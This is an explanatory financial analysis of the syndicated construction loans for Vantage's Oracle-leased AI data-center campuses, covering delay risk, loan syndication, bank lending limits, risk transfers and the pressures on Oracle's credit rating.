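A construction delay can cause losses even when OpenAI and Oracle are both able to pay. If Oracle's rent starts on a fixed date, as in Michigan, Oracle pays for a building it cannot yet use, and the lenders are mostly safe. If rent starts on completion, interest is still due but there is no rent to cover it. Once the loans are fully drawn, that interest would be about $126 million a month in Texas and $80 million in Wisconsin. The owners' equity would not help much, because Vantage would already have spent it on construction.

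The owners might have to contribute more money. Developers often guarantee to finish a building, even when the loan is otherwise non-recourse. Applied Digital promised completion guarantees for its North Dakota project, and for a Michigan project the developer's parent company gave a limited guaranty. If Vantage made a similar promise, the lenders could pursue it for at least some of the cost of finishing, but whether it did is not public.

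Replacing a failed contractor would be expensive too. For Michigan, KBRA estimated the extra cost at 7 to 13 percent of the construction contract's maximum price, and the budget included a reserve of about 12 percent for unexpected costs. For Frontier, 7 to 13 percent of $25 billion would be $1.75 billion to $3.25 billion, about as much as the owners initially invested.

The worst case for the lenders is a long delay under a lease that allows the tenant to leave. Deep News describes a data center project in which Alphabet guarantees the rent, and both Alphabet and the tenant can withdraw if construction runs more than six months late. If Oracle has a similar right, a delay could leave the lenders with no tenant and an unfinished building that no other tenant could use yet. A photograph with Ziehm's *PSC fires back in rate rule fight with Oracle* shows roof panels going onto one of the four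 Port Washington buildings on June 30, 2026.

The delayed-draw structure limits the lenders' losses at that stage, because they can normally refuse to advance more money after a default. But a half-finished data center earns no rent, so the lenders might recover more by paying to complete it. They would then be putting new money into a campus after its owners had lost their investment.

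## How does a bank sell off a loan this large?

Whoever holds the Vantage loans bears any losses on them, and an underwriter rarely wants to hold all of a loan this size. The underwriter plans to sell most of the debt and keep a smaller piece, called its hold.

### From the commitment to the final hold

Banks can arrange a shared loan in three ways, according to the *Leveraged Loan Primer* (2021) from LCD, a research service that follows the loan market. In an underwritten deal, the arranging banks guarantee the whole amount and then look for other lenders. In a best-efforts deal, they commit only part of the money, and the loan may not close if too few lenders join. In a club deal, a few banks that already know the borrower lend roughly equal shares. Club deals suit small loans, up to about $150 million according to LCD, and a best-efforts loan is risky for a developer who has to pay builders.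 *When Is a Syndicated Loan Right for Your Commercial Real Estate Business*, a customer guide from the US bank PNC, lists construction projects with tight deadlines as good candidates for underwriting.

According to PNC, the bank charges extra for the guarantee because it might have to keep more of the loan than it had approved, and the fee rises with that risk. LCD puts arrangers' fees at 1 to 5 percent of the loan for borrowers below investment grade, while large, highly rated companies pay little or nothing for an ordinary credit line.

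After signing the commitment, the underwriters usually go first to other large banks, which take big pieces of the loan for a higher fee than later lenders will get. This spreads the risk of a failed sale. Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among the banks that joined the Vantage loans at this stage.

The arranger then offers the loan more widely, to smaller banks, insurers and funds. It sends them an information memorandum, a confidential document that describes the borrower, the industry and the proposed terms and includes a financial forecast. The arranger also suggests a range for the interest margin. Lenders reply with the amounts they would provide at different margins. In LCD's example, one investor might offer $15 million at 250 basis points over the base rate, or $25 million at 275. The arranger adds up the offers and looks for the lowest margin that raises the full amount.

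Banks and funds judge these offers differently. According to LCD, banks have rarely found loans attractive on their own, so they also count the other business a borrower might bring, such as managing its cash or selling its bonds. A bank might accept a thin margin on a Vantage loan, hoping to win later work from Vantage or its owners. A fund gets none of that business, so it looks only at the loan's return, its risk and how easily the fund could resell it.

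The structure of the Vantage loans also suits banks. According to LCD, loans of up to about six years with regular repayments normally go to banks, while funds buy a different type that repays little before the end. Because the money is drawn in stages, a fund would also have to find cash whenever a builder's bill arrived. Banks were thus the most natural buyers, but they also have the strictest exposure limits.

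Once the offers are in, the arranger decides how much of the loan each lender gets. If the offers exceed the loan, the arranger scales them back, and lenders usually earn their upfront fee only on the amount they receive. A lender that offered $25 million for a 1 percent fee but got $20 million would earn $200,000. If the offers fall short, every lender gets what it asked for and the underwriters keep the remainder.

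Even in a successful sale, the lead bank normally keeps part of the loan, and buyers may draw conclusions from the size of that share. Balasubramanyan, Berger and Koepke compared banks' confidential loan ratings with how much of each loan the lead bank kept. Lead banks kept larger shares of the term loans they privately rated well, and those loans also carried lower interest margins. Keeping a large share can therefore be a sign of confidence, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a bank chose to keep $2 billion or failed to sell it.

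The whole process typically takes 8 to 12 weeks after the borrower appoints the banks, according to *Syndicated Financing*, a guide from the Singaporean bank UOB. The Vantage sale had already taken more than six months by May 2026, probably in part because of its size. According to LCD, borrowers before the 2008 financial crisis paid extra for a loan's size only above about $10 billion, while in the weaker market of the years afterward even $1 billion was hard to raise. The Texas loan alone is more than twice the pre-crisis threshold.

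### Why a financed project can still have debt for sale

Syndication changes who supplies the money, but not how much the borrower can draw or when. Suppose a Vantage vehicle needs $200 million to pay its builders in a given month. If the underwriters still own the whole loan, they provide all $200 million. If they have sold 60 percent of it, the buyers provide $120 million and the underwriters $80 million.

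This is how Business Insider's source could describe both projects as fully financed while JPMorgan was still looking for buyers. In a best-efforts deal, the projects would not be fully financed until all the debt was sold, because nobody would have promised to provide the rest of the money.

The form of the sale matters a little to the borrower. In an assignment, the buyer becomes a lender and takes over the duty to fund its share. Vantage then depends on the buyer to pay when construction bills arrive, which is one reason assignments normally need the borrower's consent. In a participation, the original bank remains the official lender and privately passes the risk and the payments on to the buyer. This is somewhat riskier for the buyer because, according to LCD, it has no direct claim on the borrower if the bank fails.

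### How separate campuses use up one limit for Oracle

Since 1863, US law has capped how much a national bank can lend to a single borrower. Congress raised the cap from 10 to 15 percent of the bank's capital in 1982, according to the Federal Register (1995). The current rules, in eCFR's *Lending Limits* (1995), allow another 10 percent if the borrower pledges collateral that the bank could sell quickly at a quoted price, such as listed shares or gold, but not a data center.

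Capital here means mainly shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. A bank with $10 billion in capital could lend one borrower up to $1.5 billion. JPMorgan has well over $200 billion, so its legal limit is above $30 billion. Money the bank has promised but not yet lent also counts toward the limit. The bank can leave out any portion it has sold if the buyer shares losses in proportion and can't demand its money back from the bank.

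Each Stargate campus has its own borrower on paper, but the lending rules disregard that separation. They combine loans to different borrowers when the same source is expected to repay them all and no borrower has other income that could repay its loan in full.

The closest official precedent is *Interpretive Letter #1074* (2006), which concerns loans to several companies that each owned wind towers and sold all their power to the same utility. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, concluded that a bank would have to combine the loans unless it could show that other buyers were willing and able to purchase the power at prices high enough to fully service the debt. A guarantee from the companies' main investor would not be enough to avoid combining them.

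The same reasoning fits the Vantage campuses well, with Oracle in place of the utility. Oracle's rent is the expected source of repayment for both campuses, and also for the Abilene vehicle that Blue Owl and Crusoe set up, although that vehicle has different owners. It makes no difference that Frontier could do well while Lighthouse failed, because OCC's *Interpretive Letter #979* (2003) stated that a common source of repayment is enough even when neither borrower depends on the other. The letter concerned loans to members of a Native American community who all relied on income from the same casino.

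A bank could argue that other companies would gladly rent the buildings if Oracle left, but under the standard in the wind-farm letter, their rent would have to cover the debt in full. At recent market rents, a new tenant at Frontier might pay slightly too little. However, neither letter concerns data centers, and how banks or their examiners have classified the Vantage loans is not public.

The common-source rule probably doesn't require a bank to combine its loans to Oracle itself with its loans to the vehicles, because Oracle has a large software business and could repay its own credit lines without any of these campuses. A prudent bank would still combine them when measuring how much it could lose if Oracle failed.

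In practice a bank's own caps usually stop it well before the law does, because few banks would stake 15 percent of their capital on one tenant. A hypothetical bank with $20 billion of capital shows how these caps work. Its legal limit is $3 billion, but it has set a cap of $1 billion for Oracle and another of $2 billion for data centers of all kinds. It has already committed:

- $400 million to the Abilene campus
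- $300 million to the New Mexico campus
- $200 million to a credit line for Oracle itself
- $1.25 billion to data centers leased to Microsoft and Amazon

The bank has $100 million left under its Oracle cap but only $50 million left under its data center cap, because its loans to the two Oracle campuses and the other data centers total $1.95 billion. So it can offer at most $50 million for Frontier and Lighthouse combined, even though it has never lent to Vantage.

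Which cap a bank has reached matters for later projects, because a bank that has reached its cap on data centers has to refuse even a campus for Microsoft. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Benzinga in April 2026, some lenders were avoiding projects with Oracle as the tenant, which had pushed developers such as Crusoe toward Microsoft. For those lenders, at least, Oracle seems to have been the constraint.

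Banks must also fund part of every loan with capital, and regulators require more of it for riskier loans. With a 10 percent requirement, a $1 billion loan would tie up $100 million that couldn't support other lending. Long-term commitments require some capital even before the borrower draws the money. So a bank with room under its Oracle cap may still turn down a construction loan because it can earn more by using the capital elsewhere.

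These constraints are tightest for very large single loans. Matthew Moniot, co-head of credit risk sharing at the investment firm Man Group, said the scale of AI data center lending was beyond anything the market had considered before. "Banks very quickly start choking," he said in Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026).

### What a shortage of buyers costs the underwriter

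In a hypothetical example, with figures not taken from the Vantage deal, a bank underwrites a $5 billion loan for a fee of 1.5 percent, or $75 million. It wants to keep $1 billion and sell the other $4 billion, but it finds buyers for only $3.2 billion. The bank is left holding $1.8 billion, which is $800 million more than it wanted.

The bank could sell the excess below face value. At 99 cents on the dollar, this would cost $8 million, a modest deduction from its fee. At 90 cents, it would cost $80 million, more than the bank earned on the entire loan. The trade calls a loss of this kind "selling through fees", according to LCD.

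The bank's cushion is smaller than $75 million because an underwriter pays the buyers' upfront fees out of its own fee, as PNC explains. If the first buyers received half a percent on their $3.2 billion, the bank would pay them $16 million and keep $59 million. It would then lose money on the deal at any price below about 92.6 cents on the dollar, before counting the interest it earns and its other costs.

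| Sale price of the extra $800 million | Loss on the sale | Fee left after the loss and buyers' fees | Buyer's extra yield per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 cents | $8 million | $51 million | about 25 basis points |
| 95 cents | $40 million | $19 million | about 125 basis points |
| 90 cents | $80 million | minus $21 million | about 250 basis points |

The last column turns a one-time discount into a yearly return. A buyer who pays 99 cents for a loan that repays 100 cents in four years gains an extra cent, or about a quarter of a cent a year. One point of discount adds about 25 basis points a year to the margin, so a loan paying 250 basis points over SOFR effectively pays about 275.

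Dividing the discount by four slightly understates the gain, because the buyer invests less than the amount on which the borrower pays interest. On a four-year loan at 6.52 percent that repays all its principal at the end, a buyer who pays 99 cents on the dollar earns 6.81 percent a year, and one who pays 90 cents earns 9.65 percent. A one-point discount would add about 50 basis points a year if the borrower repaid after two years, but only about 17 if it extended the loan to six.

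An upfront fee has the same effect as a discount. A lender that lends $100 million and immediately receives a $1 million fee has the same net cost as one that buys the loan at 99 cents on the dollar, although the accounting and tax treatment may differ. The fee can be worth more on a construction loan, because the borrower draws the money in stages. If the lender earns the fee on its full commitment at closing, it gets the $1 million even if the borrower draws only $20 million in the first year.

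### Raising the margin and finding other buyers

The commitment letter determines whether the bank or the borrower pays to attract buyers. Before 1998, according to LCD, arrangers almost never changed a loan's price after setting it, and a bank that misjudged demand could be left holding the part it couldn't sell. After the Russian debt crisis disrupted the market that year, arrangers began adding "market flex" terms, which let them change the price, sometimes within agreed limits, if lenders were reluctant. On the hypothetical $5 billion loan, raising the margin by 25 basis points would cost the borrower an extra $12.5 million a year once it had borrowed the full amount.

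When the flex runs out, the bank has to pay for any further sweeteners itself. If it offers an extra percentage point off to every buyer in the main sale, it pays $40 million on $4 billion. If it can wait and give the discount only to the buyers of the last $800 million, it pays $8 million. But lenders that paid close to full price will be unhappy to see later buyers pay much less, and some may wait for a discount on the bank's next deal.

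The bank can also seek buyers beyond the usual lenders. The Information, a technology news site, reports that AI developers have turned to a $3.5 trillion market for bonds sold privately to large institutions, where some can borrow as much as 95 percent of a project's cost. Banks have also pitched AI debt to investors in the $1.4 trillion market for lower-rated company loans. Managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), funds that borrow money to buy a broad mix of loans, are among the largest buyers in that market.

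These investors are less constrained than banks by existing business with Oracle, but they have their own requirements. CLOs, for example, normally have to diversify across industries and meet credit-rating tests. Fund managers also usually want a loan to have a rating from S&P or a similar agency, while a bank can use its own internal rating.

A bank can also wait for the borrower to refinance with bonds. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) described a group led by Morgan Stanley that planned to refinance $15 billion of debt on a Texas data center for Anthropic in the bond market as soon as the borrower had drawn the loans. Bond buyers then pay once and don't have to fund later bills. The banks hold the debt until the refinancing happens.

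A private sale is quicker. The bank, or any later holder of the loan, offers a piece to selected investors or takes bids for it. In November 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reported an auction of pieces of about a dozen data center loans by a seller whose name was not public. The Dutch bank ING and France's Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of such debt that month, some of it tied to Oracle projects, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務*, 2026).

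A seller has good reason to keep a low price private. US loan mutual funds must value their holdings at market prices when these are available, so a low price that becomes public can force other holders to mark down the same loan. Selling a participation helps keep the price private because, according to LCD, it almost never needs the borrower's consent. But secrecy also makes these sales poor evidence about the wider market, since the prices that reach the press may not be typical.

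### Significant risk transfers

A significant risk transfer lets a bank keep a loan while paying investors to absorb some of its possible losses. Banks often do this by selling credit-linked notes, bonds that repay less if the chosen loans go bad.

Suppose a bank holds $2 billion of loans and sells investors $200 million of notes that cover the first $200 million of losses. The investors hand over the $200 million at the start, and the bank pays them, say, 10 percent a year, or $20 million. If the loans lose $50 million, the investors get back only $150 million. The bank bears any losses beyond $200 million. Because the investors take the first losses, regulators may allow the bank to hold less capital against the loans, which frees capital for new lending.

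Banks have mostly used these deals for large, varied collections of loans. *Bank uses a twist on credit-linked notes for capital relief* (Sinnock, 2026) describes one on $1.5 billion of home mortgages at the US bank OceanFirst, and Hedgeweek's *Santander and Goldman Sachs prepare SRT deals backed by corporate loans* describes others on loans to companies around the world. If a lender loses 40 percent of one loan to a default, the value of a pool of 1,000 equal loans falls by only 0.04 percent, but a pool of five equal data center loans loses 8 percent, which uses up most of the protection investors provide in the example above. If Oracle is the tenant at all five data centers, the loans could default together.

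Investors want a higher return for taking that risk. According to Tech Newsday, Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, told the Financial Times that data center deals differ from traditional ones because they involve few operators, extreme concentration and significant construction risk. One remedy is to mix data center loans with other loans. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* links to a report that Spain's BBVA was exploring a transfer in which data centers might make up about a quarter of a €2 billion pool of project loans. JPMorgan and Citigroup were also seeking investors in late November 2026, with the stated aim of making room for more AI lending.

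A transfer of this kind helps a bank more with its capital requirements than with its legal lending limit. The eCFR rules let a bank subtract credit protection from its exposure only if the protection covers a single named borrower, the same legal entity that owes the loan, and comes from an approved type of provider, such as a bank or a regulated insurer. Notes sold to a credit fund to cover the first losses on a pool of loans would not appear to qualify. A credit default swap on Oracle would not appear to qualify either, because the borrower is Vantage's vehicle. Banks can still decide how much such protection counts under their own internal caps.

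### Keeping the debt

The underwriter's last option is to keep what it couldn't sell. In the $5 billion example, the extra $800 million, once drawn, would earn $20 million a year over SOFR at a margin of 250 basis points. With a capital requirement of 10 percent, holding it would tie up $80 million of capital. Selling at 90 cents on the dollar would lose the same amount, whereas the bank gets the capital back when the borrower repays.

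A bank that expects full repayment and has room on its books would rather keep the loan than sell it at 90 cents on the dollar. It might still accept 99 cents, losing $8 million to make room for another $800 million of lending and the fees that come with it. A discount of a point or two may therefore mean only that the bank needs room for new loans. A ten-point discount is harder to explain by a lack of room alone, and it is more likely that the seller, the buyers or both expect trouble with the loan.

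## Why did lenders grow wary of Oracle?

Oracle's rent is the only income behind the two Vantage loans, so a lender that hesitated over them in January 2026 was mostly judging Oracle. For years Oracle had been easy to judge because it sold database and business software, which brings in steady fees and needs little equipment. But AI data centers require it to commit money years before customers pay for the computing, and Oracle already carried more debt than the other large cloud companies. By October 2025, Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer at Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, was checking every morning how much it cost to insure Oracle's debt, according to *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026).

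### What lenders could see by January 2026

The first warnings came in September 2025, when Oracle reported remaining performance obligations of $455 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Most of the new revenue would come from OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Cyprus Mail (2025) cited. Moody's analysts saw "tremendous potential" in the contracts but pointed to counterparty risk, since Oracle was relying on very large commitments from a few customers that might not be able to pay.

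Moody's had already changed its outlook on Oracle's rating from stable to negative in July, a sign that a downgrade was becoming more likely. According to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025), the agency expected Oracle's free cash flow to be increasingly negative. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending on buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use up its savings. According to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*, S&P also had a negative outlook by December, while Fitch's was stable.

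Oracle's results in December were worse than these warnings had suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had spent about $12 billion on data centers and equipment in three months, when analysts had expected $8.2 billion. Oracle also raised its capital spending forecast for fiscal 2026, the year to May 2026, from $35 billion to $50 billion. Its shares had their worst day in almost 11 months.

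Oracle disclosed the $248 billion of lease commitments a day later, in its full quarterly filing. The total had risen by almost $150 billion in three months. Analysts at CreditSights, a credit research firm, called the disclosure a "bombshell", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). None of the $248 billion was on Oracle's balance sheet, because accounting rules don't count a lease as a liability until the landlord makes the building available. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts.

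The $248 billion in rent falls due over 15 to 19 years, so adding the full amount to Oracle's debt would overstate the problem. If the payments are spread evenly over 17 years and discounted at 6.5 percent, their present value is about $147 billion, which is still more than the $100 billion of long-term borrowing on Oracle's balance sheet at the time.

The banks that took large pieces of the Vantage loans by October 2025 made their decisions before the filing. Lenders that JPMorgan approached in late December or January could read it first, and fewer of them joined. The sale was nearly over by then, so timing alone can't prove that the leases put lenders off, but the later lenders had a reason for caution that the earlier banks didn't have.

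Lenders could also consult JPMorgan's own research. The bank's credit analyst Erica Spear expected pressure on Oracle's bonds to continue in the new year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle a ‘Show Me Story’ on Big AI Debt Bet, JPMorgan Says* (2025). Her forecast probably made the loans harder to sell, but it isn't evidence of what JPMorgan's own loan bankers thought of the debt, because banks keep their research separate from their lending.

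Shareholders were nervous as well. "Their neck is sticking out," said Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager whose firm owned Oracle stock, in Reinicke (2025), *Oracle earnings may not be enough to assuage debt, AI deal fears*. Early that month, the price of credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if the company defaults, had reached its highest level since March 2009.

### The February plan and the July downgrade

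On February 1, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year. About half would come from shares and similar securities, and the rest from a single bond sale. Oracle did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026, and it committed to keeping an investment-grade rating.

Bond investors liked the plan. Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds the next day and, including an issue of preferred stock, raised $30 billion within days. Oracle said the order book was a record and "substantially oversubscribed". Analysts at Bank of America argued that lenders had worried most about not knowing how much the big cloud companies would borrow, and that Oracle had now said how much it would.

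Within weeks of the Business Insider article, investors wanted more Oracle debt than was on offer, so January's slow sale doesn't prove that lenders were unwilling to lend to Oracle. But a fund can sell Oracle's bonds on any trading day and, unlike a Vantage lender, doesn't depend on a single campus for repayment. Oracle had also promised the bond buyers that it would sell no more that year.

In fiscal 2026, Oracle's operations generated a record $32.0 billion in cash, but the company spent $55.7 billion on data centers and equipment, above its $50 billion target. Free cash flow was therefore minus $23.7 billion. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity during the year.

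Oracle forecast capital spending of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, more than the $90 billion of revenue it expected, Outlook Business reported. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* projected that $20 billion to $25 billion would come from customer prepayments and $40 billion from new debt and equity. Morningstar said the remaining $30 billion would use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow and push its balance sheet "to its limit". It also estimated that the spending would eventually add more than $30 billion a year in recurring revenue.

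S&P had expected Oracle's capital spending to be $60 billion. On July 9 it cut the company's rating from BBB to BBB-, with a stable outlook. According to BondbloX, S&P now forecast a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, up from an earlier estimate of $24 billion, then a deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028 and positive free cash flow by 2029. S&P also thought Oracle was becoming a riskier company. Cloud infrastructure, which means renting out computing power, brought in 27 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026, and PPC Land reported that S&P expected that share to reach almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028.

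By then Oracle was the second-largest non-financial borrower in Bloomberg's index of US corporate bonds, behind Amazon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. It had $117 billion of bonds. If Oracle dropped from investment grade to junk, becoming what traders call a "fallen angel", funds that follow the index would have to sell those bonds.

One more cut by S&P would not cause that on its own, because the index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Moody's and Fitch still rate Oracle one step higher than S&P does. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, warned in the summer that a second agency might lower its rating to S&P's level by the end of the year, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext.

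Neither had done so when they reviewed Oracle on November 2. Moody's kept its Baa2 rating, the equivalent of BBB, and its negative outlook. It put free cash flow for the 12 months to August at minus $35 billion and debt at more than four times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). It also estimated that Oracle's whole AI program, including chips and leased buildings, might cost more than $500 billion, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

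Fitch's decision to keep its rating at BBB with a stable outlook is harder to explain. *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the agency expected Oracle's debt to approach 3.5 times EBITDA in fiscal 2026 and then fall. In February Fitch said that a ratio staying above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, would count against the rating. S&P put the ratio at 3.6 in May and expected it to rise to 4.4. The agencies calculate debt and earnings differently, and Fitch can wait before acting because its test requires a "sustained" breach. Even so, Fitch seems to be relying more on Oracle's forecasts for 2029 than on its current finances.

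### The November sale

On October 28 Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing. The stock rose 10.7 percent that day. Five days later Oracle filed to raise the entire $20 billion at once, half in shares and half in notes, and the stock fell almost 9 percent. It regained about 6 percent the next day, according to *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale* (Moadel, 2026).

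The sale was consistent with the October promise. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, had described the money as "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". But it contradicted Oracle's statements in February and June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. Oracle raised about $70 billion during the year instead of $45 billion to $50 billion.

The notes cost Oracle far more than its February bonds had. The table's figures come from Ehsan (2026), *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*. The spread is the extra yield, in basis points, over US Treasury bonds of similar length.

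| Notes due | Amount | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2 billion | 7.00% | 240 | 95 |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.00% | 310 | 145 (due 2036) |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.65% | 335 | 170 |

The notes cost a total of about $777 million a year in interest, an average of 7.8 percent. At February's spreads, Oracle would have paid about $162 million less. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but investors had clearly grown warier. Although Oracle had issued new shares and S&P's outlook was stable, they wanted more than twice the extra yield they had accepted nine months earlier on every maturity except the longest, where it nearly doubled.

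It also matters for refinancing the Vantage loans, since bonds that depend on Oracle's rent are unlikely to carry a much lower interest rate than Oracle's own. At 8 percent, the rate on the 2037 notes, the campuses in the earlier repayment example could support about $30.5 billion of new debt, $2.5 billion less than the loan balance that would remain.

### Can OpenAI pay?

Oracle's plan for repaying its own debt relies on its backlog of contracts, about half of it with OpenAI. S&P expected OpenAI to provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028.

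Other companies also depend on OpenAI. Microsoft disclosed in early 2026 that 45 percent of its future cloud business was tied to OpenAI, and its shares fell 12 percent. But Microsoft has other large sources of cash. Oracle had "already borrowed, already built", as Fortune (2026) put it in February, and had committed itself years before the money would come in.

The question became urgent that month, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the chipmaker Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle responded that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. Oracle's shares closed down 2.5 percent. The statement may have added to investors' concerns by reminding them that OpenAI would need to raise the money.

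OpenAI reportedly sought at least $30 billion in the autumn but closed a round of $11 billion on November 6, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, so $11 billion would cover a little over two months of it. OpenAI also has revenue, and it doesn't owe the full amount yet because its payments should grow as Oracle delivers more computing power. At that valuation, it could in theory raise $60 billion by selling about 5 percent of the company, but only if investors were willing to put in that much cash.

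Even if OpenAI pays in full, its contract covers only roughly the first five years of Oracle's leases, which run for 15 to 19. After that, Oracle will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take its place, and there may not be many candidates. Dubitsky cites a Korean newspaper's account of an October meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand.

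The Vantage lenders may get their money back before the OpenAI contract ends. But whoever refinances their loans will be lending against the later years of the lease, when Oracle may have no customer for the building.

### The case for Oracle

Negative free cash flow is normal for a company that is building something its customers have already ordered. Oracle signed its contracts before doing most of the spending, and its backlog has kept growing, reaching $664 billion at the end of August 2026. Revenue has risen as new buildings have opened. Cloud infrastructure sales grew 84 percent in the quarter to February, 93 percent in the quarter to May and 121 percent in the quarter to August, when Oracle delivered almost three times as much capacity as in the previous quarter (Oracle, 2026). If customers had been backing out or buildings had been standing empty, it would have shown up first in these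 figures.

Oracle has also changed how it pays for growth by having customers prepay for the chips or supply them in many of its newer contracts. It signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter to August and said they did not increase the capital it needed to raise. This protects lenders because Oracle borrows less and a customer that has paid for the chips has a strong reason to stay.

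Shareholders have borne a good part of the cost. About half of the roughly $70 billion that Oracle raised in calendar 2026 was equity: $5 billion of preferred stock, $20 billion of shares sold gradually over the summer and $10 billion in November. It sold the November shares at $116, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026), 11 percent below the price before the announcement. Selling shares at that discount strongly suggests that Oracle cares about its credit rating.

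Oracle also looks unlikely to run out of cash soon. Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) reported that Fitch counted more than $37 billion of cash and securities before the November sale, and only about $10 billion of debt due in fiscal 2028. Fitch expected revenue to pass $180 billion in 2029 and capital spending to fall sharply in 2029 and 2030. In the quarter to August, Oracle's operating income was $6.7 billion, almost five times its interest expense of $1.4 billion.

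On November 20 Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and aimed for more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. If it succeeds, the cash will arrive a few months before the Vantage loans first come due, which would help the banks.

A rough check against S&P's July forecasts suggests that Oracle is not fully funded. After the $5.4 billion deficit in the first quarter, those forecasts leave about $62 billion of deficits to cover by May 2028, and dividends at the current rate would take nearly $11 billion more. The cash that Fitch counted plus the November sale comes to $57 billion, so Oracle would spend everything it has and still be about $16 billion short.

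Oracle may have better information than S&P, whose forecasts are several months old. Oracle also expects more prepayments from customers and credit from suppliers (vendor financing). These could easily close the gap, though Oracle would still owe the suppliers. The $20 billion limit applies to money raised in the capital markets, so vendor financing appears to fall outside it. The "fully funded" claim is therefore plausible if suppliers and customers provide some of the money.

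### Critics of the investment-grade rating

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, accepts that rating agencies may give a company time to prove itself but thinks S&P's own forecasts don't justify giving Oracle that time. The most damaging evidence in Koharki (2026), *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, comes from a call S&P held four days after the downgrade. S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and acknowledged that Oracle's current figures didn't meet the standard. It kept Oracle at investment grade because it expected the company to collect much more cash in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts.

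The rating depends on S&P being right about 2029, and S&P's forecasts for Oracle have been poor. It raised its estimate of fiscal 2027 capital spending by more than half after talking to the company and, according to Koharki, complained of "playing catch up". A lender can reasonably give the rating less weight for that reason.

Koharki's arithmetic is less convincing. S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will grow 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 while its interest costs grow only 271 percent. Koharki concludes that Oracle's interest rate would have to fall substantially, and argues that this makes no sense for a borrower whose financial health is worsening. Taken at face value, the figures do imply that the average rate would fall by about a quarter, and Oracle's 7.8 percent notes in November make such a fall look even less likely. But interest costs could also grow more slowly than debt if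 much of the borrowing comes late in the period, or if the debt figure includes leases that the interest figure excludes. Koharki also writes that S&P expects positive free cash flow in 2028, whereas BondbloX reports a forecast deficit of about $25 billion for fiscal 2028.

Rod Dubitsky, who writes a credit newsletter, goes much further. In December 2025 Dubitsky warned that Oracle might become the largest fallen angel in history, and S&P's downgrade seven months later was a step in that direction. Dubitsky now thinks the rating is six notches too high and belongs between B and CCC, deep in junk. The main reason is leverage, which Dubitsky puts at 9.3 times earnings, about twice the agencies' figures. Most of the difference presumably comes from counting lease and purchase commitments that have yet to begin. Including them is a reasonable way to measure what Oracle has promised, but it compares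 the cost of unopened buildings with today's earnings, before those buildings have brought in any revenue.

Dubitsky's best argument is that Oracle's customer prepayments are closer to loans, because Oracle still has to deliver the computing. They made up nearly half of its $23 billion of operating cash flow in the quarter to August. Without them, free cash flow would have been around minus $16 billion instead of minus $5.4 billion. Oracle is right to count the prepayments as a strength, because it doesn't have to borrow that money from banks. But customers won't pay again when Oracle delivers the service, so some of the cash it expects in later years has in effect already arrived.

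Dubitsky also estimates that Oracle's building program would fall about $172 billion short if its customers paid 75 percent of what they had promised, and about $514 billion short if they paid 25 percent. By these figures, each 10 percent of missing payments costs about $68 billion, and the program roughly breaks even if everyone pays in full. The calculation seems to assume that Oracle could not sell the unused capacity to anyone else. That is too harsh if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but not if demand for AI computing falls everywhere.

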